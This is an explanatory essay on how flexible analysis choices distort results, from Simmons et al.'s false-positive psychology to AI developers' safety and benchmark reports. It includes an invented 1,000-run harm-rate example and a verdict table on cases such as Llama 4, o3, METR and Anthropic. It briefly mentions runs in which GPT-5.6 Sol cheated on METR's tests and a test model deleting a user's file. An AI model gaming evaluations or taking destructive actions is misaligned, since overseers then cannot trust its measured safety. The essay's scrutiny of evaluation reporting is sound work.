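*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed how far honest-looking choices can distort a result. The researchers had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. According to their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The song could not have changed their ages, but the researchers had not made up any data.

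They then reported what they had left out. They had tested 34 students, some of whom heard a third song, and had checked the results after about every ten students instead of deciding in advance when to stop. They had also collected eleven other answers from each student and used one, the father's age, to adjust the comparison. Without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

To measure the effect of such choices, researchers simulated thousands of experiments on random data with no real effect. With a significance cut-off of 0.05, about 5% of these experiments should still appear to find something.

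| Choice the researcher leaves open | Experiments that find a false effect |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three groups | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues argued that researchers adjust their analyses in their own favor because the right choice is ambiguous and they want a publishable result, not because they are dishonest. In about 30 articles on reaction times, they found researchers discarding responses as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these limits is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one gives the desired result.

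A developer reporting on safety often wants to find no harm, and the freedom to adjust its methods helps it do that. It can split one kind of harm across several labels so that each looks rare, as happened with the psychiatric side effects in Study 329. It can also stop testing early, since a small test easily misses a real danger.

The usual remedy is for the developer to write down, before the test starts, how many runs it will do, what makes a run invalid, who will judge unclear cases and what it will compare the result with. Drug companies do this in a trial protocol. An AI developer could do it without revealing the plan early by publishing a hash of the document before the test and releasing the document with the results.

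Advance specification also matters when developers say they ran only one analysis. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016) quotes the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who point out that an analyst who ran a single analysis might well have combined the variables or excluded cases differently if the data had been different. The analyst may have looked at the data, found one approach natural, and never noticed making a choice.

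Simmons and colleagues added two reporting rules. Researchers who exclude observations should also report the result with them included, and researchers who adjust for a variable should also report the result without the adjustment. They did not think that posting the raw data was enough, because few readers will download and analyze it. A journal that lets authors leave a group out of the article would presumably also let them leave it out of the posted data.

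### Running every defensible analysis

A rule chosen before the result is known can still be arbitrary. Steegen et al. (2016) therefore proposed a "multiverse analysis", in which researchers repeat the analysis with every reasonable combination of choices and publish all the results.

Steegen et al. reanalyzed a published survey of 275 women. The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. listed five choices the researchers had made, such as which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates. Where they could, they took the alternatives from the same researchers' other papers. That gave 120 consistent combinations, and the effect was significant in seven. Chance alone would produce six on average.

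The method also shows which choice matters. A second survey, of 502 women, asked about social politics, and the effect on the answers was significant in about half of 210 combinations. Most of the variation came from women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was nearly always significant when the analyst counted them as single and almost never when the analyst counted them as in a relationship. This vaguely worded option largely decided the result, and more analysis of the other choices would not have helped.

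In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed that analysts list the analyses that are justified by theory, statistically valid and not duplicates of one another, then plot all the results so that readers can see which choices change them. The analysts then test whether the whole set of results would be surprising if there were no effect. Simonsohn (2020) reports that of three published findings tested this way, one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

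Both methods assume that the alternatives are about equally good, and people can disagree about that. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to the method, observes that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) asks what it means to call options arbitrary when one may be better justified. If one choice is clearly correct, the results of the others are irrelevant. For example, Waymo has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes to get a fair human benchmark, so a critic can't treat a count of crashes as an equally good alternative.

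### 1,000 runs and a 5% limit

In this invented example, a developer has promised not to release a model that behaves harmfully in more than 5% of test runs. It does 1,000 runs. Its staff class 30 as harmful, 870 as harmless, and 60 as invalid because the test harness failed. They can't agree on the other 40. In one of those 40, the model deleted a file that the user may have wanted to keep.

| | Invalid runs stay in the total (1,000) | Invalid runs left out (940) |
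|---|---|---|
| Disputed runs count as harmless | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Disputed runs count as harmful | 7.0% | 7.4% |

Removing the invalid runs changes the rate by less than half a point and never moves it across the limit. Reclassifying the disputed runs changes the rate by about four points and moves it across the limit. Chance can't explain that difference, because the 95% intervals, roughly 2.0% to 4.3% for the 3.0% figure and 5.5% to 8.8% for the 7.0% figure, don't overlap.

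A developer that published 3.2% could truthfully say that it had been strict with itself, because leaving out the invalid runs raises the rate. But those runs change the rate by only 0.2 points, so a reviewer should ask for the 40 disputed transcripts instead of arguing about the runs.

Two people should read them separately, without knowing how the developer classed each one. If 17 or fewer of the 40 are harmful, the model is within the limit whichever total the developer uses. If 21 or more are harmful, it is over the limit either way. How the developer treats the invalid runs matters only if 18, 19 or 20 are harmful.

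The reviewer should also check that the developer has not marked harmful runs "invalid". At least 21 of the 60 runs marked invalid would have to be harmful to push the rate from 3.0% past the limit, and a random sample of ten would then include at least one harmful run more than 99% of the time. Checking the runs marked harmless takes longer, because the reviewer would have to read about 115 of the 870 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 21 misfiled runs.

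### Verdicts on the earlier cases

The table applies the questions to one adjustment from each case.

| Case | Adjustment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Study 329 | The abstract gave results only for four outcomes outside the protocol | Unjustified. The outcomes in the protocol showed no significant benefit, and the reanalysts never received the plan that was supposed to prove the others came first. |
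| Tesla | Tesla merged manual driving with and without active safety features | Unjustified on the published evidence. Autopilot's advantage grew from 43% to 62%, and Tesla took the old figures off its website. |
| Waymo | Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes | Justified. The correction comes from a regulator's estimate, and Waymo's advantage is still 73% without it. |
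| o3 | OpenAI announced a score that used "aggressive" computing settings | Acceptable for a research demonstration, but a poor guide to the product. Outsiders could not redo it, and the released model scored far lower. |
| Llama 4 | Meta entered a version tuned for conversation | Unjustified. The tuning suited the voters who set the score, and the public version ranked 32nd instead of second. |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR counted cheating runs as failures | A justified rule, but the result is not robust. |
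| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI put Astra's score with its own harness beside standard-harness scores for other models | The harness was justified, but the comparison was not. |
| Anthropic's research speed | The public report gave an estimate of 1.97 as "less than a factor of 2" | True but misleading, because it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold. |
| Hugging Face incident | The reviewers cut their estimate of lost activity from 7.5% to between 3% and 4% | Probably sound, but readers can't check it, because OpenAI removed the reasons. |
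| Claude Opus 4.6 survey | Anthropic reported staff answers after five of 16 people had changed theirs following questions from the company | Unjustified unless Anthropic questioned the other 11 in the same way. It should have published the first answers too. |
| Gujarat | The researchers did not cap extreme pollution readings | Justified. They gave reasons and published the capped result, which was about half as large. |

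Waymo's correction makes the two counts more comparable, which is the purpose of asking about equal treatment, even though changing only the human figures may look unequal.

The answers to these questions are mixed for METR's rule for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had a good reason for the rule, fixed it in advance, applied it to earlier models too and published the results under alternative rules. But those alternatives gave time horizons more than six times as long. The good answers are strong evidence that METR did not choose the rule to get a convenient figure, but they don't make the 11.3-hour figure reliable, and METR itself declined to rely on it.

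A late adjustment can also be justified. METR corrected its curve fitting in March 2026, long after it knew the results, but the error would have needed correcting whether the fix raised or lowered the figures.

Anthropic's case is the closest call of these. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version of the August report, where Anthropic's central estimate of how much AI had sped up research was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which supports the public wording. But it also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and in the public version it said only that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's best estimate was defensible, but the public version left out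 the company's doubt about whether the true figure was above or below two.

### Objections to the questions

Outsiders can rarely prove intent. Volkswagen blamed technical faults until it admitted what its software did, and few companies will make such an admission. But readers don't need to prove intent to decide whether to believe a figure, because an honest analyst who has talked himself into a convenient choice misleads them as much as a dishonest one. A reviewer can call an adjustment unjustified based on the six questions, but should keep the word "manipulation" for cases with evidence of motive, such as internal messages. A court or regulator that wants to punish a company may have to prove intent, but it can demand the company's documents.

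Reporting rules can make dishonesty easier to prove. Simmons and colleagues wanted authors to list everything they had measured and to begin the list with "only". A developer that doesn't mention failed tests has merely left something out, but if it has to write "we ran this test only once", a log or a former employee's account can prove the statement false.

A developer can fix its rules in advance even though AI models change every month, because it only has to set the rule before each test, which takes hours. A rule from the previous year may be wrong, and by 2026 some of METR's and Anthropic's own tests could no longer measure the newest models well. When a developer changes its rule, it can apply the old and new versions to the same runs once and publish both results.

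For problems that nobody foresees, developers can use blind analysis, which Steegen et al. describe as making the choices on data whose labels someone has temporarily removed. Staff could decide whether a strange run is valid without knowing which model produced it. Readers can also check whether changes over time keep favoring the developer. If changes had nothing to do with the results, and each was equally likely to help or hurt the developer, five in a row would all help it only about 3% of the time.

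Some reviewers also choose analyses to get the answer they want. Suppose eight of ten defensible analyses of a test put the model below the limit. A hostile reviewer could add 30 poor analyses that all put it above the limit, then announce that only 20% support the developer. Nettle, in *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, warns against this and argues that the set should contain only reasonable analyses of the same question. Steegen et al. concede that deciding what is reasonable is subjective. They also say that their method sets no threshold for calling an effect robust, so nobody should settle the question by counting how many analyses fall on each side.

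The best protection is to ask the reviewer the same six questions. The reviewer and the developer can each propose analyses, with reasons, before either sees the results. If they disagree about including an analysis, they should publish its result with both sides' arguments so that readers can judge. The Study 329 reanalysts partly did this by publishing their coding.

Finally, sceptics can demand one reanalysis after another, and a company could spend more on answering them than on safety. A developer can reasonably refuse a request if nobody would defend the analysis without knowing its result, if the analysis answers a different question, or if simple arithmetic shows that it could not change the conclusion. In the 1,000-run example, such arithmetic settles most arguments about whether to count the invalid runs, but it does not justify refusing the request for the 40 disputed transcripts.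 New tests cost much more than new calculations, and even Simmons and colleagues wanted reviewers to demand exact replications only selectively.

Developers can avoid most of the work of reanalysis by releasing their raw data, as Waymo does with its crash and mileage files, so that sceptics can do the calculations themselves. A developer that keeps its data private has less reason to complain about repeated requests for reanalysis, since nobody else can do it.
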